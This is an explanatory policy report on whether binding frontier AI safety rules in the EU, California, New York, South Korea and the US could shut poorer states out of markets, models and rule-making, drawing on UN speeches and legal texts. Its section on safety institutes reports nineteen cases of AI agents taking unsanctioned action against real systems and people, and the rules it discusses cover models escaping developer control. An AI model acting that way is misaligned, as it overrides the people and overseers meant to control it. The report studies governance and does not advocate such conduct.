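# Could frontier AI safety standards become gatekeeping criteria that exclude poorer states?

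## What frontier AI safety standards require, and what they could withhold

Frontier AI safety standards are government requirements for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They set which tests a developer must run, what it must publish, and whom it must tell when something goes wrong. The binding ones are new. The European Union's took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and low- and middle-income countries (here "poorer states") had almost no part in writing either. On 23 September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

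Dar was talking about calls to slow the development of the strongest models. Pakistan takes those calls seriously, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), but Dar objected to who would do the slowing. Geo News reported in *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) that Dar warned a safety agenda could end up shutting countries out of the technology if a few set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back.

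The same worry applies to tests, thresholds and certificates. Gatekeeping here means using a criterion that insiders write and judge to decide which states get access to a market, a technology or a vote. Whether frontier AI safety standards could come to work this way depends largely on what the rules contain.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces a legal definition of "general-purpose" to the EU's AI Act of 2024, under which such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker sells it. Claude Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, was at the frontier in June 2026. A model that stays the same drops out of the category as others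 improve.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the EU's is 10²⁵. A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. It would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116 days.

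Lawmakers favor compute thresholds because a developer knows the figure before training starts and an outsider can, in principle, check it. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. California's legislature acknowledged this when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need separate legislation. For now, most developers fall far below the threshold. Using outside estimates of compute, Schwab and colleagues place even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below it as of July 2026. The cost of crossing the threshold is a large part of the argument that these rules spare poorer states.

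An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Britain set one up in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The tests, called evaluations, are attempts to find out what a model can do or tends to do, such as help with a cyberattack. In July 2026 the British institute reported that over ten evaluation runs it had recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that almost every evaluation body there lacked the authority to act on its own results.

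Certification is a formal finding by a recognised body that a product, a company or a state meets a standard. For example, an auditor can certify that a company manages AI in line with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. No current law requires developers to get a certificate before releasing a frontier model, though some researchers have proposed certifying whole states.

### The rules in December 2026

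Four of the instruments below are in force. New York's is a signed law that starts on 1 January 2027.

| Instrument | Trigger | Duties | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Any general-purpose model on the EU market; stricter tier presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; in the stricter tier also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Any provider selling or supplying the model in the EU, wherever it is established | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
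| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Report at release, incident reports; for large developers also a published safety framework and risk summaries | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
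| South Korea AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further conditions set by decree | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; report to the science ministry | AI businesses, including foreign ones whose conduct affects Korean users or markets | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for defying a corrective order |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) | A classified threshold of cyber capability | Voluntary: government access for up to 30 days before wider release | Nobody | None |

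The EU's rules reach furthest. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model above the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier. Most large developers meet their duties through a code of practice, but they may use another method if they can show that it works as well.

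artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out what signing it involves. Before release a developer writes a safety framework, tests the model and hands the EU's AI Office a report on its risks. It may go ahead only if it has judged those risks acceptable by criteria that it set out and justified in its own framework, which the AI Office sees in full. It must also give outside evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, and report incidents that hit critical infrastructure within two days. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect a model or order its recall.

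The Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is lighter and mostly about disclosure. It targets "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Any developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer must also follow the safety framework it has published, and the state can fine it if it does not. The law does not allow California to take a model off the market.

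New York legislators cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. But it also gives New York's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so its requirements may grow without a new vote.

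The fines differ substantially. For a company with $500 million in revenue, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue per violation. The EU's 3% would be fifteen times that. The EU's fixed maximum of €15 million also applies to small firms, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could legally be fined up to three times its turnover. The Act does, however, oblige the Commission to keep fines proportionate. South Korea's fine is much smaller, and its science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any.

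Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly bars reading any of this as a licensing requirement.

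Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) complained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read it. The review exempts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption helps poorer states, because open-weight models are the only advanced AI they can run without asking an American company for access.

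Binding rules on developers are rare worldwide. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that only the EU required a model's developer to carry out evaluations.

### The network of safety institutes

A small group of governments that test models also compare their methods through an international network. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and it was the only founder that the World Bank does not class as a high-income economy.

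The network's influence is indirect, since it cannot license or bar a model. The EU's code of practice tells developers to consult officially endorsed information from the network when they list the risks a model might pose. A shared view among ten members about what counts as a risk can therefore influence the legal duties of any company that wants to sell in Europe. A government outside the network has no comparable way to influence those duties.

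Treaty-making shows a similar pattern. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, and eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the other six were rich. Schwab and colleagues report that none was African, and that Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

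### What a standard could withhold, and whom it could judge

Complaints about exclusion tend to run together three losses that have different causes and different remedies.

Safety law can most clearly harm a state by closing a market to its companies. The European Commission can order a model withdrawn from a market of 450 million consumers, but the order would apply only to that model, and another developer from the same country could go on selling there.

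A developer or its home government can cut off people and other governments from a model or the chips needed to run it. The clearest case so far comes from *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. In mid-June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one at a time. Neither episode rested on a published safety standard. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask what criteria the White House was using and why it had restricted Anthropic. The restriction did not last, and a successor, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by December. For some time, though, foreign users' access depended on a decision in Washington that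 they could not have prepared for.

A state may also have access to every model it wants but no say in what counts as safe. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in 2026, exists partly to address this complaint, but it cannot bind states. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes the secretary-general, António Guterres, asking states to use the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems.

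A standard's effect also depends on whether it assesses a model, a company or a state. The classified American benchmark assesses models. California's law mainly assesses companies, by their revenue, their disclosures and whether they keep their commitments. A standard for states could let a state's companies trade or its researchers buy chips only if its laws and regulators were good enough. Specialists call a formal finding that they are "jurisdictional certification". None of the five instruments in the table assesses states in this way.

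*美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese military press, interprets the American rule on trusted partners as the start of a US-controlled certification system that exports American safety standards and restricts entry to a small group. That goes beyond the order, which doesn't mention certificates or foreign governments and ties the choice of partners to innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. But the article's concern has some basis, because the order gives no criteria for becoming a partner. A foreign hospital or ministry that wanted early access would have no stated requirements it could meet to qualify.

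### The historical comparison and the four views

People who fear exclusion often cite a nineteenth-century precedent, the standard of civilization, which European powers used to decide which states had full rights in international law. Among other things, European lawyers looked at whether a state's courts and officials protected the lives and property of foreigners in ways that Europeans recognised.

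Capitulations were agreements that exempted foreigners in the Ottoman Empire and some other states from local courts and taxes. European governments later made legal reform a condition of giving up these privileges, and they alone decided whether a reform was good enough.

There are four competing views on whether AI rules resemble any of this. The first is that safety standards will sort states into insiders and outsiders. The second is that the standards bind a handful of rich companies and protect poorer states, which would suffer from an AI disaster without having built the system that caused it. The third is that chips, money and decisions about access, rather than safety standards, exclude poorer states. The fourth is that poorer states should define and test safety themselves.

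Defenders and critics of the standards disagree largely about whether they test companies or countries. Defenders can point out that the statutes place every duty on a developer or a provider. Critics answer that such rules can still become a test of countries in practice, for instance if only institutes in certain states may vouch for a model.

People who object to standards that exclude poorer states disagree about who should judge whether AI systems meet them. Those who want Kenya or Bangladesh to run its own evaluations assume that foreign regulators would accept the results, or that the results would be worth having even if they did not. Those who expect the standards to divide states into insiders and outsiders doubt that foreign regulators would accept the results, since under present rules the European Commission decides what satisfies the EU's AI Act and the National Security Agency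 decides what crosses the American threshold.

Complying with a standard does not always bring admission. In Europe it does, at least for a model, because a developer that meets its duties may sell. But compliance would not have helped a foreign customer of GPT-5.6 in June, whose access depended on an official's approval. The capitulations are the classic example of this problem, because a state could reform its courts and then wait decades for foreigners' legal privileges to end.

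The last disagreement is over whether safety rules are the only barrier facing poorer states. If they are, or if they control the other barriers, making them fair would open access to both markets and technology. If there are other, independent barriers, a poorer state could meet every safety rule in the table and still lack chips, the money to buy them and membership in the network.

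## The view that safety standards will sort states into insiders and outsiders

Dar's warning to the Security Council condenses a longer argument. Different critics of AI governance supply different parts of it, and put together it runs like this:

1. A few states and companies write the safety standards for frontier AI.
2. Meeting those standards takes money, laboratories and staff that poorer states lack.
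3. Governments and developers then make access to markets, models or chips conditional on meeting them.
4. The states that wrote the standards also decide who has met them.
5. An advantage that began in wealth therefore becomes a difference in legal status.

The conclusion goes further than the familiar point that AI may widen inequality. A country that lacks only the money to build an AI laboratory can catch up by growing richer. If other states have classed it as unqualified, it also needs their consent, which they may have reasons to withhold.

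People who hold this view can accept that frontier AI is dangerous, and Dar based his objection on that danger. In the speech reported by Geo News, he said the risks of uncontrolled AI would fall on everyone, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He also welcomed the recognition that no company or country can manage the risks alone, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026).

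### Who writes the standards

At the UN in September 2026, several poorer states' main complaint was that they had too little say in writing AI rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, asked the General Assembly for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said, "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules".

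These demands differ slightly. Mottley wanted a say for every state, while Lamola spoke for Africa. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a proposed fund to build countries' capacity. She and Lamola also linked AI to their countries' minerals, as Jahangir and Hendrix note in their collection of the speeches. Congo can use its cobalt to bargain, while Barbados has no comparable resource.

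The complaint draws on a much-repeated figure from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. Of the UN's 193 member states, seven had taken part in all seven AI governance initiatives the report examined, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

The advisory body chose non-UN initiatives that spanned regions. They were the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The body counted a state as a participant if it had endorsed the text or, for the convention, joined the drafting. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

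The figure of seven reflects the sample, which included a G7 statement that only G7 countries could endorse, so no more than seven states could have taken part in everything. The figure of 118 is more reliable, because a single endorsement would have taken a state off that list and 61% of the UN's members had none. But the sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, even though nearly every state belongs to UNESCO, and it left out the laws that now bind frontier developers. The count measures which states were present when governments drew up mostly voluntary texts, and a state could be absent from all seven without losing access to a market.

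Much has changed since 2024, mainly inside the UN. The Global Dialogue, which is open to every state, met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027. Sunil Geness, who travelled from Johannesburg to the Geneva meeting at the UN's invitation, reported in *UN Dialogue on AI will write rules, Africa cannot be a spectator* that the UN also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. Geness wrote that the next chapter of AI must not be written "around Africa, or for Africa". On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, 2026).

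Interest in AI has also grown. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the 2026 General Assembly, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Repeating the count with the Global Dialogue included would leave few if any states at zero, but a recount that again excluded UN bodies might give much the same result as the original. A newer tally, the *Global Index for AI Safety 2025*, covers only 40 countries, six of which had signed all five of the international safety declarations it tracks. Its sample is too different from the original count's to show a trend.

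Small groups still do the detailed drafting. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts only two members of the safety institutes' network, Kenya and Singapore, as part of the Global South, and Singapore is richer than most of Europe. In September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, which 22 leaders supported at the start. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a single set of global principles and standards. South Africa belongs to the G20, but Pakistan and Barbados do not, and Congo is represented only through the African Union.

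Companies also help write the rules. They set their own risk criteria under the EU's code of practice, and some have called for wider standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation systems that states could use to assess those models. The critics' claims about who writes the rules are therefore well documented.

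### What it costs to meet them

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the cost argument most clearly. It argues that developed countries, by setting standards and building evaluation systems first, make compliance and participation more expensive for countries that arrive later, leaving developing countries with heavy compliance burdens and little influence over the decisions. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and most of the report's contributors work at Chinese institutions, though a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the programme behind it.

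That mechanism is plausible, and familiar from other fields in which early movers set the rules. But the passage gives no estimate of the cost and no example of a country or company that has paid it. For frontier AI, such an example would be hard to find outside China. The heavier duties start at a compute threshold, which the EU sets at 10²⁵ FLOP. If Mistral and Cohere fall below it, a developer in Kenya or Pakistan is very unlikely to be above it.

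This could change, because the threshold is a fixed number while computing gets cheaper. A developer with 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example, a tenth as many, would cross the EU's threshold in about 116 days. A well-funded Indian or Brazilian laboratory could do that within a few years while remaining far behind the frontier. To sell in the EU, it would then have to carry out evaluations, report incidents and take cybersecurity measures. The Commission can raise the threshold as technology advances, and whether it does will matter a good deal to latecomers.

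A government that wants to test models itself faces a separate cost. *Open Veins* puts the average budget of the new safety institutes at $10 million, with staffs of a few dozen. A middle-income government could find that money, so budgets alone are a weak explanation for why so few have institutes. Staff are probably harder to find and keep, because companies also want people who can test a frontier model for cyber or biological risks. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how companies in richer countries draw researchers away with higher pay and better equipment. ("Global Majority" is their term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised.)

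Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that the UN's scientific panel has also concluded that access to AI tools is not enough and that countries need institutions able to evaluate them. She cites OECD figures showing that only 39% of OECD members require a risk assessment before the public sector deploys an AI system. Most rich countries would therefore also fail a strict test of national AI regulation. That may be a reason to expect that nobody will impose one soon, though a critic might answer that the rich members would be judged leniently.

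So the gap in capacity is real and well recorded, but the claim that standards themselves already burden poorer states is mostly a forecast.

### Who controls access, and who judges

Access can depend on a standard only if somebody can refuse access. The European Commission can do this by ordering a model off the EU market. Its refusal is tied to a published standard, but does not depend on the provider's nationality.

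The American restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 in June were nearly the reverse, because people and organisations lost access without a published standard. The gatekeeping argument holds only if these two kinds of control combine, so that a published standard decides which countries' people and companies get access, and this has not happened.

Some proposals would move towards this kind of sorting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called on the Council to support licensing for frontier AI. Developers would then need approval before releasing a model, whereas the EU now lets them release it on their own judgment and face the regulator afterwards. Licensing would require deciding who approves developers whose own countries have no regulator that others trust, a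 question today's rules avoid. If foreign regulators did so, these developers would depend on governments that had no obligations to them.

It is ordinary for the Commission and the National Security Agency to apply their own governments' rules, just as Kenya's regulators would judge any company selling in Kenya. The European case is different because the market is so large, and the American case because the criteria are secret. A developer in Lagos can read the EU's rules and hire lawyers to argue about them, but it cannot check whether the American benchmark is fair to it.

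Even rich states worry about depending on others' judgments. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly of the need to audit AI models independently instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). If France has this concern, the line between insiders and outsiders could separate the United States and China, which have the strongest developers, from nearly everyone else, rather than rich countries from poor ones.

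Dar proposed moving decisions into UN forums open to all states. Guterres asked for something similar in November, including common methods for verifying risks and "credible and independent oversight", Xinhua reported. The American government has refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Pakistan has also become a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated. Membership may give Pakistan a say in that body's texts, but not in what the EU or the United States requires.

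American refusal partly weakens the gatekeeping argument, because it makes a single worldwide standard and list of qualified states less likely. But it also strengthens the argument, because it leaves whichever governments control the large markets and the best models to judge which states qualify.

### How wealth could become status

People who hold this view tend to predict that standards will sort states into insiders and outsiders without explaining how. The most likely way is through mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts test results from another country's laboratories. The World Internet Conference's contributors recommend that major economies take the lead in recognising one another's test results and certificates in high-risk uses of AI.

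Suppose the EU required safety tests for frontier models and accepted foreign test reports only from institutes in Britain, Japan and Singapore. A Japanese developer could have its model tested at home, while a Pakistani developer with an equally safe model would have to pay a foreign laboratory or persuade the EU to recognise a Pakistani one. The two developers would face different requirements because of where they came from. Even if Pakistan's laboratory became as good as Japan's, the developer would remain at a legal disadvantage until the EU recognised that laboratory. No rule now in force works this way, and a recognition scheme with open, published entry conditions might not produce this result either.

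The same report includes a remedy for exclusion that could itself work against poorer states. To stop powerful countries from walking away from agreements, its contributors propose continuously assessing how well countries take part and linking the results to each country's international reputation. The proposal is aimed at the great powers, but it would grade whole states, and a country with three officials working on AI would probably not score well.

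Critics have drawn parallels with colonialism. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who has worked on the African Union's AI strategy, speaks of "colonial AI" and, in Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026), compares control over AI's resources, knowledge and terms of exchange with that of the colonial period. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance argue in their *Joint statement* (2026), issued for the Geneva meeting, that AI's current path is consolidating "neocolonial structures of development".

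Ndiaye is talking about economic control, not legal status. The joint statement isn't about legal status either. Its main target is the American and Chinese companies that, by its figures, control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Its five demands include public computing power, an end to "AI extractivism" and corporate accountability. The demand that bears most directly on standards is "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which all states share a duty but those most responsible for the problem do more. Compute thresholds already follow a version of this principle, since they put the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

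The comparison with the nineteenth-century standard of civilization in particular is an inference from the structure of the argument. In both cases, insiders would define the qualification and decide when outsiders had met it. Dar, Ndiaye and the two civil-society coalitions object to parts of that arrangement, but it would be wrong to attribute the comparison to them.

### Missing from the forum or shut out by the rule

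A defender of the standards can reply that most of this evidence is about which states help write the rules, not which states the rules exclude. Pakistan has no seat in the network of safety institutes, but the EU's AI Act does not treat a Pakistani model differently from a French one. Giving Pakistan a seat would let it take part, but would not remove a discriminatory rule, if there were one.

States also stay away for their own reasons. The Council of Europe's convention is open to countries outside Europe, yet Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025, not even the Latin American states that had helped negotiate it. Some governments dislike the agenda. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," so Nigeria may not want to join a club devoted to AI risk.

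Critics answer that the people who take part in drafting a rule decide what it will test. In ITWeb Africa's *Africa's voice cannot be ignored on AI*, a South African official named Sondlo says that a country that does not work out how to govern AI now will be "playing by other people's rules". Okolo and Raji argue that inviting countries to the margins of a meeting, or asking them to sign a finished text, is not inclusion. Membership of the safety institutes' network can also have legal effects, as its link to the EU's code of practice shows.

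There is evidence that poorer states' absence affects the content of the standards. *Open Veins* says the new institutes have a mandate to monitor frontier capabilities such as biological and cyber risk, but none to assess the AI systems already in use in the Global South. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI policy, warns of "governance dependency" because standards developed in high-resource settings are unlikely to fit African ones. This shows that the standards neglect people in poorer states, but not that they shut those states out. For example, a test that ignores how a model performs in Hausa leaves Nigerian users less protected, but it does not keep a Nigerian developer out of the European market.

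A better answer for the critics is that the forums where nearly every state has a voice, such as UNESCO and the Global Dialogue, do not produce binding results. The binding rules come from the European Union, California, New York State and South Korea. Poorer states can therefore gain a good deal of representation, as they have since 2024, without gaining more influence over the decisions that open or close a market.

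Okolo and Raji go further, arguing that the spread of EU rules abroad, often called the Brussels effect, compels Global Majority countries to conform to frameworks that overlook their needs. Their own survey gives this mixed support. Bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU does. But the African Union's strategy uses its own categories, including environmental harm and threats to African values, and a leading Nigerian bill has no risk levels at all. So far, legislators seem to have chosen what to borrow from the EU.

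Insiders also have a reason to let others in. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of recent work on AI governance, suggests that the strongest argument for wider participation is the practical one that a regime has to be global to work, because dangerous actors can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Rich states therefore have an interest in bringing Pakistan and Congo under the rules, but much less interest in letting them write those rules. Critics fear that these countries will be expected to follow the rules without having a say in them.

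## The view that safety standards bind a few companies and protect poorer states

The rules in force in December 2026 put the expensive work on a few developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and impose no obligations on Pakistan or Congo as states. Defenders of the standards consider this their main merit. On this view, a frontier safety standard is like a rule about truck brakes. The manufacturer pays, and pedestrians are safer wherever it sells the truck, including those who will never own one.

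Some safety work is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's benefit leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. If a developer discovers before release that its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and fixes the problem, people in Kinshasa are as safe from that model as people in California. Congo pays nothing for this protection and could not get it by testing the model itself after release, because by then others would already have the model.

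If this view is right, poorer states would benefit considerably from stricter standards in the EU and California, even standards they did not help write.

### Harms that come from abroad

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that frontier models should concern poorer states. They focus on AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Developers are building most of it in rich countries and China, but they argue that it will do disproportionate damage where state institutions are weak, wars recur and exports depend on cheap labor.

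They expect companies to bring offshored work such as telemarketing and IT services home and automate it. They also expect armed groups to get better weapons. They argue that groups lacking the knowledge and computing power could get the systems from foreign sponsors, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are accused of supplying drones in Sudan. A dictator could use AI agents to watch dissidents around the clock, with less reason to fear that they would refuse an order out of conscience. People in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which the researchers think leaves them more open to manipulation. The last two harms on their list are the further subordination of local cultures and AI that acts against human values, which they think could cause mass deaths or even human extinction.

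Frontier safety standards address only some of the harms that Abungu and colleagues list. California's list of catastrophic risks overlaps with theirs on weapons and models that escape their developers' control, and developers who sign the EU's code of practice must also assess harmful manipulation. But neither set of rules stops a company from closing a call centre in Manila, or a government outside Europe from using AI to watch its own citizens. Defenders can fairly say that the standards address the deadliest harms on the list, but much of what Abungu and colleagues fear could still happen even if every developer complied fully.

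Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) are more optimistic. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, written for Brookings, an American think tank, they argue that lasting innovation depends on safety. Their starkest example is a 2022 ransomware attack in Costa Rica that hit more than 20 government agencies, led the government to declare a national emergency and cost about 2.4% of a year's GDP. They credit the spread of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, partly to security that reassured its users. They also praise the International Atomic Energy Agency for building safety into its nuclear aid, and contrast this with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated.

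These cases are better evidence for spending on safety at home than for relying on foreign standards. Costa Rica shows how much a badly defended state can lose in an attack, but that attack did not depend on AI, so AI tests in San Francisco would not have prevented it. M-PESA's security came from the people running the service. Wiaterek and her co-writers themselves recommend that poorer countries build their own capacity and take part in international rule-making.

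### How far the protection reaches

California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require the victims to be American, but its $1 billion damage threshold protects rich places better. In a country with a GDP of $15 billion, an attack as costly relative to GDP as Costa Rica's would do about $360 million in damage and wouldn't meet the definition if it injured nobody. The EU's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU's own market, so it might not cover a harm confined to West Africa.

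Poorer states are not automatically told about dangers either. When a developer reports a serious incident to EU or California authorities, neither jurisdiction's law obliges those officials to warn a government such as Kenya's.

Early access is even harder to share, and the safety it provides is more like a scarce good than a public one. A hospital or bank that gets a model with strong hacking skills before criminals do can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses. The trusted partners who got GPT-5.6 first in June had that head start. A bank in Lagos that gets a model on the same day as criminals has no time to prepare.

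Open-weight models pose a different problem, because anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards. Their exemption from the American review keeps them easy to get but removes a check that might have protected their users.

Testing also has limits wherever it happens. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A defender can answer that imperfect protection is still worth having when it costs Congo nothing, which seems right to the extent that the costs do stay elsewhere.

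### Whether poorer governments want it

Few African governments press for safety standards, though on this view the standards would protect them and place little burden on them. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* covers 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African states and the African Union, along with thirteen national AI strategies and the African Union's own. Its two researchers graded every strategy "high" for its emphasis on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's got "high" for attention to safety, and six got "low". The dangers governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. The grades are rough because they rest on the researchers' own reading, and speeches are a weak guide to what officials do, but the tilt toward development is too strong to be explained by these limits.

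One explanation is that governments short of hospitals and electricity put off safety as a luxury. The essay argues that this is only partly right, because some of the harms have already occurred. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has documented attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. The essay also argues that no country can cope alone with longer-term dangers, such as concentrated power and the loss of human oversight. Defenders of the standards start from the same premise, but the essay concludes that African governments should help write the safeguards, and it does not encourage them to rely on those written by others.

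A defender might say that this neglect makes outside protection more valuable, because Zambians need somebody to test the models if their own government shows little interest. This is a reasonable point about Zambians' welfare, but it doesn't give the testers Zambia's consent.

Poorer states have backed the idea that developers should carry the main burden of keeping AI safe. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, as quoted in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023), said that companies and others building frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The UK government listed Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries that endorsed it.

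Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

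Shared incident reports and wider access to evaluation would partly fix the weakness described above, because a government in Nairobi would learn of dangers that only Brussels or Sacramento learns of under today's laws. The signatories also say that stronger oversight must not make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries.

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries backed the appeal, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They include the president of the European Commission and Finland's president and prime minister. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

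Five of the twenty countries are poorer states: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Kazakhstan and Türkiye are fairly close to the World Bank's high-income threshold. No low-income country signed, and no country in Latin America or South Asia did either.

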